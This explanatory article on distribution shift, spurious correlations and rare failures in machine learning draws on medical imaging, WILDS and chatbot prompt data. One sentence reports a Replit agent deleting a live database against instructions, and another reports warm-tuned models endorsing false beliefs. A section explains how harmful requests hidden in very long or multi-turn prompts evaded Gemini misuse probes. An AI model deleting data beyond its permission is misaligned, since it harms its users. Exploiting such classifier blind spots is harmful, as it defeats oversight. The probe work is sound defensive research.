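# Distribution shift, spurious correlations and rare events: why accuracy alone does not predict reliability in deployment

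## What test accuracy measures and what deployment asks for

Developers of machine-learning systems fit a program, called a model, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. In supervised learning, the most common setting, each example pairs an input with its correct answer, or label. For instance, the input might be a chest X-ray and the label a radiologist's finding of whether the lung has collapsed. The developer fits the model to one collection of these pairs, the training set, and tests the finished model on a separate collection, the held-out test set. Test accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right.

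Test accuracy is usually the headline figure for a model, but it can mislead about deployment, when the model is used on real cases after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, describes an "evaluation gap" in which tests before release often fail to predict how systems behave afterwards. This can happen even when a test is carefully run.

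### Training, testing and the distribution behind both

Training is a search for low average error. A loss function assigns a cost to each prediction, given the correct answer; the simplest assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. The average loss over the n training examples is the empirical risk:

R(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f is the model, x an input and y its label. Models are ordinarily trained by empirical risk minimisation, which means picking a model that makes this average as small as possible from all those a chosen design can express. In practice developers minimise a smoother substitute, because the right-or-wrong loss is computationally very hard to minimise directly. The formula has no term for why an answer is right, so if the make of the scanner helps to predict the diagnosis in the training set, a model that uses it gets a lower average.

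A low training error is little evidence that a model will do well on new data, since a model can reach zero error by memorising. *Generalization*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, compares two students preparing for an exam. Ellie memorises the answers to past papers, while Irene learns the patterns and gets 90% of questions right. Ellie scores 100% if the exam reuses past questions, but if the questions are new, she may be unable to answer them, while Irene can still expect 90%. The test set corresponds to the new questions.

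In the standard theory, a "new" example is one drawn independently from the same probability distribution as the training examples, called the training distribution. This distribution states how often each combination of input and label occurs. The theory therefore assumes that no example influences which others appear, and that the frequencies stay the same throughout training and testing. Developers usually try to meet these assumptions by shuffling the data they have and splitting it at random. The two sets then resemble each other, whether or not they resemble the data the model will receive in deployment. For example, if a hospital's X-rays all come from two scanners and a single year, the test set will contain only X-rays from those scanners and that year.

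Under this assumption, the test score estimates the expected error, which is the probability that the model is wrong on a new example drawn from the training distribution. Nobody can compute this probability exactly, because nobody knows the full distribution. But if the developer fixed the model before looking at the test set, the share of test examples it gets wrong is an unbiased estimate, just as a poll of randomly chosen voters gives an unbiased estimate for the whole electorate. Training error is not an unbiased estimate, because the developer chose the model to fit the training examples.

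### How precise the estimate is

Suppose a model gets 95% of 10,000 test items right. Each item behaves like the toss of a weighted coin, so elementary statistics gives the typical error of the estimate. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that developers report it with every score. For a score s on n independent items marked right or wrong, the standard error is

√(s(1 − s)/n) = √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022,

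or about 0.22 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 0.43 points here, so it runs from 94.57% to 95.43%. If the developer repeated the exercise with many new test sets from the same distribution, about 95 in every 100 such intervals would contain the true accuracy.

The margin of error in measured accuracy is widest for a model that is right half the time. For that worst case, Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* calculates that a margin of one percentage point either way at 95% confidence requires 10,000 test items. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes 40,000. The calculation relies on an approximation for large samples; a stricter bound, valid at any sample size, raises the 10,000 to roughly 15,000.

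These margins hold only if the items are independent and the test set is unseen, and both conditions often fail. Reading-comprehension tests include several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. On one such test, DROP, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. Reusing a test set raises the chance that some score is misleading. If 20 models each have an independent 5% chance of a score that is misleading by luck, the probability of at least one such score is about 64%. A developer who designs the next model after seeing the last one's result is also, in effect, fitting to the test set.

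### What the interval leaves out

Suppose, though, that the developer has done all this properly. The interval of 0.43 points still concerns further draws from the training distribution and nothing else. Write P for that distribution and Q for the deployment distribution, from which the cases in actual use come. Then

accuracy under Q = accuracy under P + (accuracy under Q − accuracy under P).

A bigger test set reduces uncertainty about accuracy under P. It does nothing for the bracket.

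Suppose the X-ray model with 95% test accuracy is used at a new clinic, where one patient in ten is imaged with a portable scanner that was absent from the original data. If the model is right on half of those images and 95% of the rest, its accuracy at the clinic is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. The drop of 4.5 points is about ten times the stated margin. Testing on a million images from the same source as the original data would have cut the margin to 0.04 points, but it would not have given a better estimate of the model's accuracy at the clinic.

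Theory limits how far accuracy under the deployment distribution Q can differ from accuracy under the test distribution P, but the limit is loose. In the classical form given in *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), the two accuracies differ by no more than a distance between the two distributions. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any single event. The bound follows because the model being right is one such event. If the distance is 0.2, a model with 95% accuracy under P could have anywhere from 75% to 100% under Q. Knowing the distance also requires knowing something about deployment. *Dive into Deep Learning* concludes that without some assumption linking the two distributions, nothing follows about performance on the new one.

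A language model's test score can be ambiguous in another way, because the test is often a benchmark, a fixed list of questions. The score may describe accuracy on exactly those questions or on a wider population of similar ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy has a wider uncertainty interval because it must account for chance in which questions were included. NIST's *New Report* on the work points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark, and the scores cannot show whether users' requests are like them.

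### Three questions about deployment

Engineers had a concept of reliability long before machine learning. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes its definition from an international standard, which describes reliability as the ability of an item "to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions. Test accuracy doesn't specify a time period or conditions of use, or distinguish the failures that matter from those that don't. For an AI system, reliability is how dependably it performs across the conditions, repetitions and rare cases of its intended use. People who ask whether a system is reliable may want to know different things, and a test score is more informative about some of them than others.

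One question is about level, meaning how high accuracy will be in use. A hospital needs this number to decide how many radiologists should double-check the model. The bracketed term in the equation above is directly relevant to it.

Another question is which of two models will do better. Test scores can rank models correctly even when they are far from the accuracies in deployment. If models with 95% and 93% on the test fall to 85% and 83% at the new clinic, the buyer who chose by test score still got the better model. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that the real contribution of benchmarks to the field has been rankings. Researchers built a dataset named ImageNot to match the photograph collection ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When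 they trained the leading designs of the ImageNet years on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Absolute accuracies do not carry over like this, even between similar datasets. Hardt does not extend the finding to the tests that now combine many tasks into one ranking of language models, where adding a few weak models can change the order of the top ones.

A difference in accuracy must also be larger than the sampling noise to support a ranking of models. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, reports that a two-point gap on a few thousand items is often within that noise. Testing both models on the same items helps because they tend to make errors on the same ones, so part of the random variation cancels in the difference. For two models near 95% accuracy on 10,000 items, the standard error of the difference is about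 0.31 percentage points if their results are uncorrelated and 0.22 if the correlation is 0.5.

Deployment also requires an estimate of how often serious failures will occur. Accuracy is poorly suited to this because it counts all errors equally. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that the success rate of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, does not distinguish a harmless formatting mistake from the deletion of files. In one of their cases, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

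### The argument against relying on the score alone

These considerations combine into an argument with four premises.

1. A test score is evidence only about the distribution that supplied the test examples.
2. Deployment supplies cases from a different distribution.
3. Models with the same score can depend on different cues in the input, and some of those cues fail in deployment.
4. Serious harm can come from events too rare to move the score.

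Therefore the score alone cannot establish that a system is reliable.

The opening premise is mathematical, and nobody seriously disputes it. The claim that deployment differs is empirical, and read literally it is almost always true. For example, a hospital that trains a model on last year's patients cannot have next year's in its test set. The size and kind of difference matter, since a change in how common a disease is affects a model differently from a change in what doctors count as the disease. There is reason to expect a large difference for general-purpose systems. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) observes that real tasks typically involve more complexity and variability than curated tests do.

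Two models with the same test score can lose different amounts of accuracy in a new setting because they may rely on different cues. A developer therefore can't measure the loss once and subtract it from every later score. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a dataset of lung images in which the pictures of collapsed lungs often included a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can do well on test images from the same source but miss patients who haven't been treated yet, while another model with the same score may rely on the lung. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that models can diverge in this way even when their training differs only in the random numbers used at the start.

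Models with the same test accuracy can perform very differently on new data. Among models that Miller and colleagues trained to spot tumours in tissue samples, those with 95% test accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is guessing on a yes-or-no task, to 95% on samples from a hospital absent from the training data. Test accuracy alone could not have shown which of them would work there. This is one of their exceptional cases, and the relationship between the two accuracies was far more regular on most of the datasets they studied. Language models can also have similar test scores but differ in reliability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models fine-tuned (trained further) to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those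 of more reliable models.

Rare events can make accuracy a poor guide to reliability even when the distribution doesn't change. Suppose a system fails disastrously in one case in 100,000, both in testing and in use. Those failures lower its accuracy by a thousandth of a percentage point, which is too small to detect with a margin of error of 0.43 points. But at a million cases a day, they amount to ten disasters daily. Aviation regulators work with far smaller rates, and Rabanser and colleagues cite a US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Accuracy can therefore fail to predict reliability for two independent reasons, and showing that deployment matched the test data perfectly would rule out only one of them.

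A system with a high test score may well be reliable, and a developer who also knows how deployment differs from the test, or has tried the system on data from elsewhere, may have good reason to think so. The main reply to the argument that accuracy alone does not predict reliability is that, in practice, models with higher test scores usually do better on other data too, a pattern known as accuracy on the line.

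## The kinds of distribution shift

How much accuracy a model loses in deployment depends on how the deployment distribution Q differs from the training distribution P. A developer can often calculate the new accuracy from the old test results if the only change is that a clinic sees more of one kind of patient than the training hospital did, but those results may not be informative if doctors have changed what they count as the disease. Researchers therefore classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes and which stays fixed.

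### Two ways to split a distribution

Let X be the input and Y its correct answer. There are two equivalent ways to write the frequency of each pair as a product:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X given Y)

For chest X-rays, P(X) is how often each kind of image turns up, and P(Y given X) is how often the lung has collapsed in images of a given kind. P(Y) is how common collapsed lungs are, and P(X given Y) describes what X-rays of collapsed and healthy lungs look like. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) links the choice between the two products to whether a model predicts effects or causes. The product that starts from P(X) is convenient when a model predicts an effect from its causes, such as a crop yield from rainfall. Diagnosis from X-rays predicts a cause from its effects, since the disease produces the image, and for such problems it is convenient to start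 from P(Y).

The main types of shift follow from these factors. Subpopulation shift needs one more variable, G, for the group that a case belongs to.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | A speech recogniser receives more phone calls and fewer studio recordings |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Pneumonia becomes three times as common but looks the same on an X-ray |
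| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | Often P(X) | A hospital lowers the blood pressure at which it diagnoses hypertension |
| Subpopulation shift | P(G) | P(X, Y given G) | A clinic has older patients, but each age group is like the same age group in training |

In subpopulation shift, the distribution changes from α₁P₁ + … + αₖPₖ in training to β₁P₁ + … + βₖPₖ in deployment. Each P is one group's distribution, and the matching α and β are that group's shares of the cases before and after the shift.

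Definitions of concept shift differ on whether P(X) must stay the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) requires this, while other authors require only that P(Y given X) changes. The same paper notes that concept shift can occur when classes are relative to a frame of reference. For example, a laptop that counted as fast ten years ago may not count as fast now.

### Cases that fit two labels

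Suppose a photo-sorting model trains on equal numbers of cats and dogs, then receives 80% cats in deployment, and the cats and dogs look the same as before. This is label shift. It is also covariate shift, because the mix of photos has changed but each photo's correct label has not. A label shift is also a covariate shift whenever the input fully determines the label, but a covariate shift is not always a label shift. If one breed became more common among the cat photos, the inputs would change and each photo would keep its correct label, but the cats as a group would look different than in training, so this would be covariate shift only.

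When an input leaves room for doubt, label shift usually changes how likely each answer is given that input, whereas covariate shift does not, so it matters which one a developer assumes. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and 10% of patients in the training data are sick. Shadows then appear on 17% of training images. At a new clinic they appear on 31%. If this is label shift, shadows are as common among sick patients and among healthy ones as before, so 30% of the clinic's patients must be sick. If it is covariate shift, patients with a shadow are as likely to be sick as before, as are patients without one, so only about 16% are sick. Both accounts fit the clinic's images perfectly. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states more generally that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two.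 A developer needs outside knowledge to choose between them. For example, knowing that the disease causes the shadow and that there is an outbreak in the area would favour label shift.

Both changes can also happen together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies shifts of the form

Q(x, y) / P(x, y) = h(x) × g(y),

where h depends only on the input and g only on the answer. Setting g to 1 gives covariate shift and setting h to 1 gives label shift. Any sequence of covariate and label shifts has this form. A disease that becomes more common only among older patients may not fit it. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes an assumption, called sparse joint shift, that covers such a case: the joint frequency of disease and age changes, but patients of a given age and diagnosis look as before.

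Whether a shift counts as concept shift can depend on what the developer includes in the input, X. The correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can change after an election. If X is only the wording of the question, this change is concept shift. If X also includes the date, the correct answer to each input stays the same. The model then receives dates that were missing from its training data, which is no easier for it to handle.

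Subpopulation shift is similarly ambiguous. Suppose that among patients with a certain mark on their X-ray, 10% of the younger ones and 40% of the older ones have a disease. If 80% of the patients with the mark are younger, 16% of all patients with the mark have the disease. If only 30% are younger, 31% do. The rates within each age group are unchanged, but for a model given the image without the patient's age, this is concept shift, because the same image now has a different probability of disease.

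### Calculating accuracy for a new mix

When the groups are known and stable, the effect of a new mix is simple arithmetic. Take a diagnostic model that is right for 95% of younger patients and 70% of older ones. At the training hospital, 80% of patients are younger, so its accuracy is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

At a clinic where only 30% are younger, it is

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 70% = 77.5%.

The model is exactly as good as before for any given patient. The drop of 12.5 points comes entirely from the mix.

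A developer can calculate the model's accuracy at the clinic from the hospital's test set by weighting patients by age group. If the test set has 10,000 patients, 8,000 are younger and 2,000 are older. To match the clinic's age mix, each younger patient should count 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times and each older one 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times. The model was right about 7,600 younger patients and 1,400 older ones, so the weighted count of correct answers is 0.375 × 7,600 + 3.5 × 1,400 = 7,750, or 77.5% of 10,000.

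This is importance weighting. For covariate shift in general, let A(x) be the probability that the model is right on input x. Then

accuracy under Q = sum over x of Q(x) × A(x) = sum over x of P(x) × [Q(x)/P(x)] × A(x).

The second step only multiplies and divides by P(x), so it introduces no error. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight. The developer scores each test prediction 1 if right and 0 if wrong, multiplies the score by the weight of its input, and averages the results. This requires no labelled cases from the clinic. Under label shift, the weight is Q(y)/P(y). Developers can also apply the weights during training, so that the cases most common in deployment count for more.

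Weighting makes the clinic's estimate less precise because most of it now depends on the 2,000 older patients. Its standard error is about 0.72 percentage points, compared with 0.42 for a test on 10,000 of the clinic's own patients. The reweighted test set gives about as much precision as 3,350 new cases from the clinic.

### Where weighting fails

The calculation above is possible only if the hospital recorded each patient's age. Without those records, the developer knows only that overall accuracy was 90%. The model might have been right for all the younger patients and half of the older ones, or for 87.5% of the younger patients and all of the older ones. Its accuracy at the clinic would be 65% in the first case and 96.25% in the second.

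If age is missing, the developer can try to estimate the weights from the images themselves. One method is to train a second classifier to tell hospital images from clinic images, then convert its probabilities into the ratio Q(x)/P(x). This is difficult because images vary so much. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) object in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that weighting needs very large samples to keep its variance down, and that the same input is unlikely to occur in both samples when there are a huge number of possible inputs.

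Weighting also fails if some deployment inputs never occur in training, because P(x) is then zero and the ratio is undefined. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) therefore assumes overlap, which means that every input possible in deployment is also possible in training. The earlier portable scanner example violates this assumption, because one patient in ten had an image unlike any in the test data. Reweighting the other images cannot show how the model handles those. If the model is 95% accurate on the familiar images, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%.

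A model can fail in deployment even when the difference between training and deployment inputs looks tiny. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give an example on a number line, where the training inputs sit at odd positions and all have the answer 0, while the deployment inputs sit at even positions and all have the answer 1. The positions are so close together that any interval contains nearly the same share of each set. No input has two different answers, so the covariate shift assumption holds. Yet a model that fits the training data perfectly is wrong on almost every deployment input. They also show that reweighting the training examples to resemble the deployment inputs can greatly improve a model on one task and badly damage it on another, even though the training data for the two tasks are indistinguishable.

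A lack of overlap also makes concept shift hard to define, because it is unclear what it means for the correct answer to have "changed" on an input that never occurred in training. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes to use optimal transport, which pairs training inputs with deployment inputs so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, and to define concept shift by comparing the answers within each pair.

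The most serious failure occurs when the correct answers change. Suppose a hospital revises its diagnostic criteria, which reverses the correct answer for 10% of patients, while the patients stay the same. If the model was 95% accurate for both groups, it is now right about 95% of the unaffected patients and 5% of the others, or 86% overall. Importance weighting would still estimate 95%, because the inputs are as frequent as before, which makes every weight 1, and the test set still has the old answers. As Breitholtz and Johansson point out, no statistical test can verify the covariate shift assumption, since unlabelled inputs don't show whether their correct answers have changed.

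### Why the distance bound is too loose

Miller and colleagues quote a bound that applies even when a developer cannot calculate the new accuracy. Accuracy can change by no more than the total variation distance between P and Q. In the age example, this distance is 0.5, because the share of younger patients falls from 80% to 30% and nothing else changes. The bound therefore places accuracy at the clinic between 40% and 100%, and the true figure was 77.5%.

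Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a standard version with a separate allowance for concept shift:

error under Q ≤ error under P + distance between the inputs + average difference between the correct answers.

Their distance is twice the total variation, so the upper bound on the clinic's error rate is 110%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%.

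The bound is loose because the distance is the largest difference in probability over all possible events, whereas only the event that the model makes a mistake matters. The distance is also impossible to estimate accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues address both problems by considering only events on which two models of the chosen design could disagree. A developer can approximate this narrower distance by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. The more errors the classifier makes, the closer the distributions are. But the new bound includes another term, the lowest combined error that any single model of that design could achieve on both distributions. Measuring it requires labelled deployment data, which the developer lacks. The impossibility theorems show that this limitation does not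 come from the method of proof. Without such labels, neither a small distance nor a small combined error is enough to guarantee success, even under covariate shift.

Breitholtz and Johansson tested how useful these bounds are for neural networks. They surveyed 25 bounds and found that none of the source papers had calculated the whole bound. They selected or adapted four and calculated them on two tasks, recognising handwritten digits and identifying chest X-rays with no abnormal finding. Although they built both tasks so that covariate shift and overlap held, and assumed that the importance weights were known exactly, all four bounds were vacuous. Some became informative when the researchers used part of the training data to fit a preliminary network and measured how far the final network had moved from it. Of the bounds that needed no deployment labels, the tightest was based on importance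 weighting. But the guarantee applied to the average over a family of slightly varied networks, and a developer would normally deploy just one.

### Natural shifts in test collections

Because theory provides so little guidance, most knowledge about the size of the effect comes from experiments. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), the standard collection of naturally occurring shifts, contains ten datasets with differences between hospitals, cameras, countries, users and years. Some test models on groups absent from training, others change the proportions of familiar groups, and a few do both. One set of satellite images, for instance, tests models on later years than those in training and also scores them on the world region where they do worst.

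The gaps were large for the models of the time. On the tumour images that Miller and colleagues later studied, average accuracy fell from 93.2% at the training hospitals to 70.3% at a new one. Models that identified land use from the satellite images were 32.3% accurate in the worst region, compared with 48.6% for models whose training data included recent images. Models that detected toxic online comments had an average accuracy of 92.2%, but only 56.0% on the worst group, when comments were grouped by the demographic identity they mentioned and whether they were toxic.

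Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large performance gaps, so these gaps are not typical of all natural shifts. They also examined other shifts, including road scenes from different locations and restaurant reviews from different users, but left them out because performance barely fell.

They also explain why a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. If a model counts wheat heads well in European fields and badly in North American ones, the North American wheat may grow more densely, which would make counting harder for any model. A better comparison keeps the test data fixed and changes the training data. If a model trained on North American fields does well there, the shift caused the first model's errors. The satellite figures above come from such a comparison, but the tumour figures do not, so part of the tumour gap could in principle reflect harder images.

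Large gaps persist in newer work. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), Shen, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise machine-written peer reviews. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, it caught 99.9% of machine-written reviews from the same benchmark. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 3.4% of machine-written texts from another benchmark, which covers ten kinds of writing and 27 language models. Both the topics and the models that produced the text had changed. Shen and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to human writing on unfamiliar topics, which their detectors often labelled as machine-written with near certainty.

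### Shifts in what users ask

A chatbot's inputs are whatever people type, so they change as people do. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured how such changes affect performance, using an evaluation called LENS. They took the English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024, and divided them by date, location and type of user, with users grouped by how early they had joined and how often they wrote. They then fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 portions of the data, producing 81 models.

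In each of 192 settings, a model trained on one portion of the data answered prompts from another. GPT-4o, a stronger model, judged whether its answers were better than those of the same base model fine-tuned on data that matched the new prompts. The models trained on mismatched data lost 73% of these comparisons on average. This "loss rate" does not measure a fall in accuracy, because a model could lose most comparisons by a small margin while giving acceptable answers throughout.

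The average also combines very different results. For shifts over time, the mismatched models lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, so being out of date was only a slight handicap, though it tended to grow with the delay. They lost 87% and won 2% for shifts between types of user, and lost 88% and won 1% for shifts between locations.

The measured distance between the prompts does not explain this pattern. On a similarity scale where random samples of WildChat score 0.96, prompts from different periods scored 0.54 and prompts from different types of user scored 0.61, yet the shift between user types hurt performance far more. One likely reason is that both models in the comparisons over time had trained on the earlier months, so they shared much of their data, whereas in the other comparisons they had trained on data from separate groups of people. Seegmiller and Preum treat all of these as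 covariate shifts. But several OpenAI models wrote the answers in WildChat, so the style of answer that counted as correct may also have differed between portions, which would add some concept shift.

### Longer inputs than a safety classifier has seen

The same problem affects the classifiers that AI companies use to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks using a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the language model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. Running a probe adds little computation because the language model computes those activations anyway.

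The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, because training on long ones takes a lot of computing resources. But users can paste in whole code repositories. To test this shift, the researchers placed harmful requests before, after or inside large amounts of ordinary code, producing prompts of up to about a million tokens (words or parts of words). A standard design, the attention probe, missed 10% of harmful requests in short prompts and 88% in long ones. A simpler probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% in short prompts and 99% in long ones. Averaging explains the second probe's failure, because a 100-token request makes up about one part in 9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt and so hardly affects the mean.

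Importance weighting could not have predicted this, since the training data contained no long prompts to weight. The comparison that Koh and colleagues recommend rules out the possibility that harmful requests are simply harder to find in long prompts. When the team included long prompts in the training data, an attention probe missed only 1.3% of the harmful long ones, though training it cost 22 times as much.

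The number of turns in a conversation also matters, though the cause is less clear. The attention probe missed 36% of harmful conversations that developed over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the team instructed to do the same classification, missed 14% of them, compared with 9% of short harmful prompts. Conversations whose purpose emerges gradually therefore seem harder to classify in general, not just for a probe with the wrong training data.

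For long prompts, Kramár and colleagues found a remedy that takes less compute than retraining. They redesigned the probe to score every stretch of ten tokens and use the highest score, so that harmless code could no longer lower the score of a prompt containing a harmful request. The new probe missed 3% of harmful long prompts, although it had not been trained on any. It also wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, while the original attention probe flagged almost none.

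## What makes a correlation spurious

Whether a shift damages a model depends partly on which input features the model relies on. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example, a program trained to distinguish cows from camels. In the training photographs, most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the program can keep its training error low by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach. Researchers call the link between grass and cows a spurious correlation, and the grass a spurious cue or shortcut.

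Researchers agree that the correlation in the cow example is spurious, but not on what makes it so. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examined 287 papers on the subject and found that only 4% used the causal definition that is standard in statistics. More often, researchers called a correlation spurious because it would not carry over to new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), could do harm (28%) or was not one that a human would use (18%). Some papers gave several of these reasons. Most of the reasons fit one of three definitions, which classify some ordinary cases differently.

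### Three definitions

Let Z be a cue in the input and Y the correct answer.

On the causal definition, Z is spurious if it is associated with Y but does not cause it. Formally, P(Y given Z = z) depends on z, but setting Z to z directly would not change the probability of Y. For example, replacing the grass around a cow with sand does not turn the cow into a camel. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, attributes such associations to coincidence or to an outside variable.

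Under the stability definition, Z is spurious if its association with Y, that is, P(Y given Z = z), varies between environments such as hospitals, countries or years. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of cow photographs have a green background and another where 90% do. If camels appear on sand at the same rates, a rule based on the landscape alone is right 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second, but it is wrong about every cow photographed on a beach.

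On the purpose definition, Z is spurious for a given purpose if a model that relies on it serves that purpose worse than a model that ignores it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a similar idea, a model's dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". They also state exactly what it means to ignore a cue:

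f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is the input as it would have been with Z set to z and everything else unchanged. For example, an analyst may want a model to predict how helpful readers will find a shoe review, whether or not the reviewer liked the shoes. Its prediction should then stay the same when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!".

| Cue and task | Causal definition | Stability definition | Purpose definition |
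|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, for recognising cows anywhere | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
| A symptom, for diagnosing a disease | Spurious | Not spurious, if the disease stays equally common | Not spurious |
| Moonlight, for predicting the tides | Spurious | Not spurious | Not spurious |
| A chest drain, for finding urgent cases of collapsed lung | Spurious | Depends on whether the environments include untreated patients | Spurious |

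### Symptoms and moonlight

The causal definition is too broad for prediction. A symptom can be a dependable sign of a disease without causing it. Under this definition, diagnosis from X-rays would have almost no legitimate cues, because the disease produces the image. *Spawrious* (2023), which presents a set of test images for spurious correlations, adds the condition that the label does not cause the cue. Symptoms then no longer count as spurious, but cues that share a cause with the label still do. Bell and Wang give the example of moonlight and tides, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the brightness of the night would not affect the tides, but a model might predict the tidal range fairly well from that brightness.

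The stability definition handles moonlight correctly, but it needs an amendment for symptoms. Under label shift, the association between symptom and disease varies. In the earlier example of a shadow on X-rays, a patient with a shadow has a 47% chance of being sick when 10% of patients are sick and a 77% chance when 30% are, although the shadow is as good a sign of the disease as before. Arjovsky and colleagues have a numerical example with the same feature:

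X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Here X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of it, like a symptom. The best prediction of Y from X₁ alone is always X₁ itself. The best prediction from X₂ alone is X₂ multiplied by σ²/(σ² + ½), a coefficient that is 0.95 when σ² is 10 and 0.50 when σ² is 0.5. This coefficient changes even though the process that produces X₂ from Y stays the same. Veitch and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only environments in which Y has the same distribution. Under that restriction, a symptom is a stable predictor of disease if its frequency among the sick and its frequency among the healthy are each the same in every environment.

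Deciding which environments to compare is harder, and Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely specify them. If the comparison includes every conceivable distribution, every correlation is spurious, because some distribution breaks it. With too few environments, a spurious cue can look stable. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that training methods that search for stable associations therefore work only if the spurious association varies across the training environments.

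*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) suggests that one dataset could be enough to identify a spurious correlation. If every cow picture contains a cow but only 80% contain grass, grass cannot be what makes them cow pictures. But a symptom that appears in 80% of patients would fail the same test, even though the disease causes it.

### The chest drain

The chest drain in the earlier example is a tube that doctors insert after diagnosing a collapsed lung. Like a symptom, it is a consequence of the disease, so under the amendment in *Spawrious* it is not spurious either. It may also be a stable sign across hospitals that treat the condition in the same way. But a model that recognises drains is no help for triage, which means moving urgent cases to the front of the queue, because it correctly identifies treated patients, whom doctors already know about, and untreated patients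 have no drain.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in a well-known model for reading chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the collapsed lungs the model had missed, noticed that many of those patients had no chest drain, and then labelled the drains in the test set. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated.

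This comparison does not prove that the model used the drain, because lungs that need one may have collapsed further, making the collapse easier to spot. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, provide stronger evidence. They trained a network on X-rays in which 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others did not. They then tested it on 100 images, split equally among the four combinations of drain and disease. The average AUC over ten training runs was 0.995 on images where drain and disease were both present or both absent, but 0.226 on images where only one was present. In the second group, the network gave a healthy patient with a drain a higher score than a sick patient without one in about 77% of comparisons. Building on a large pretrained medical model did not remove the problem, as one such classifier was overconfident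 about disease in patients with drains and underconfident in patients without them.

The cue can also make a model look biased for reasons unrelated to anatomy. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) investigated why models detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other. Chest drains were not equally common among men and women in the data. The performance gap was statistically significant with the natural mix of drains, but not after the researchers balanced that mix.

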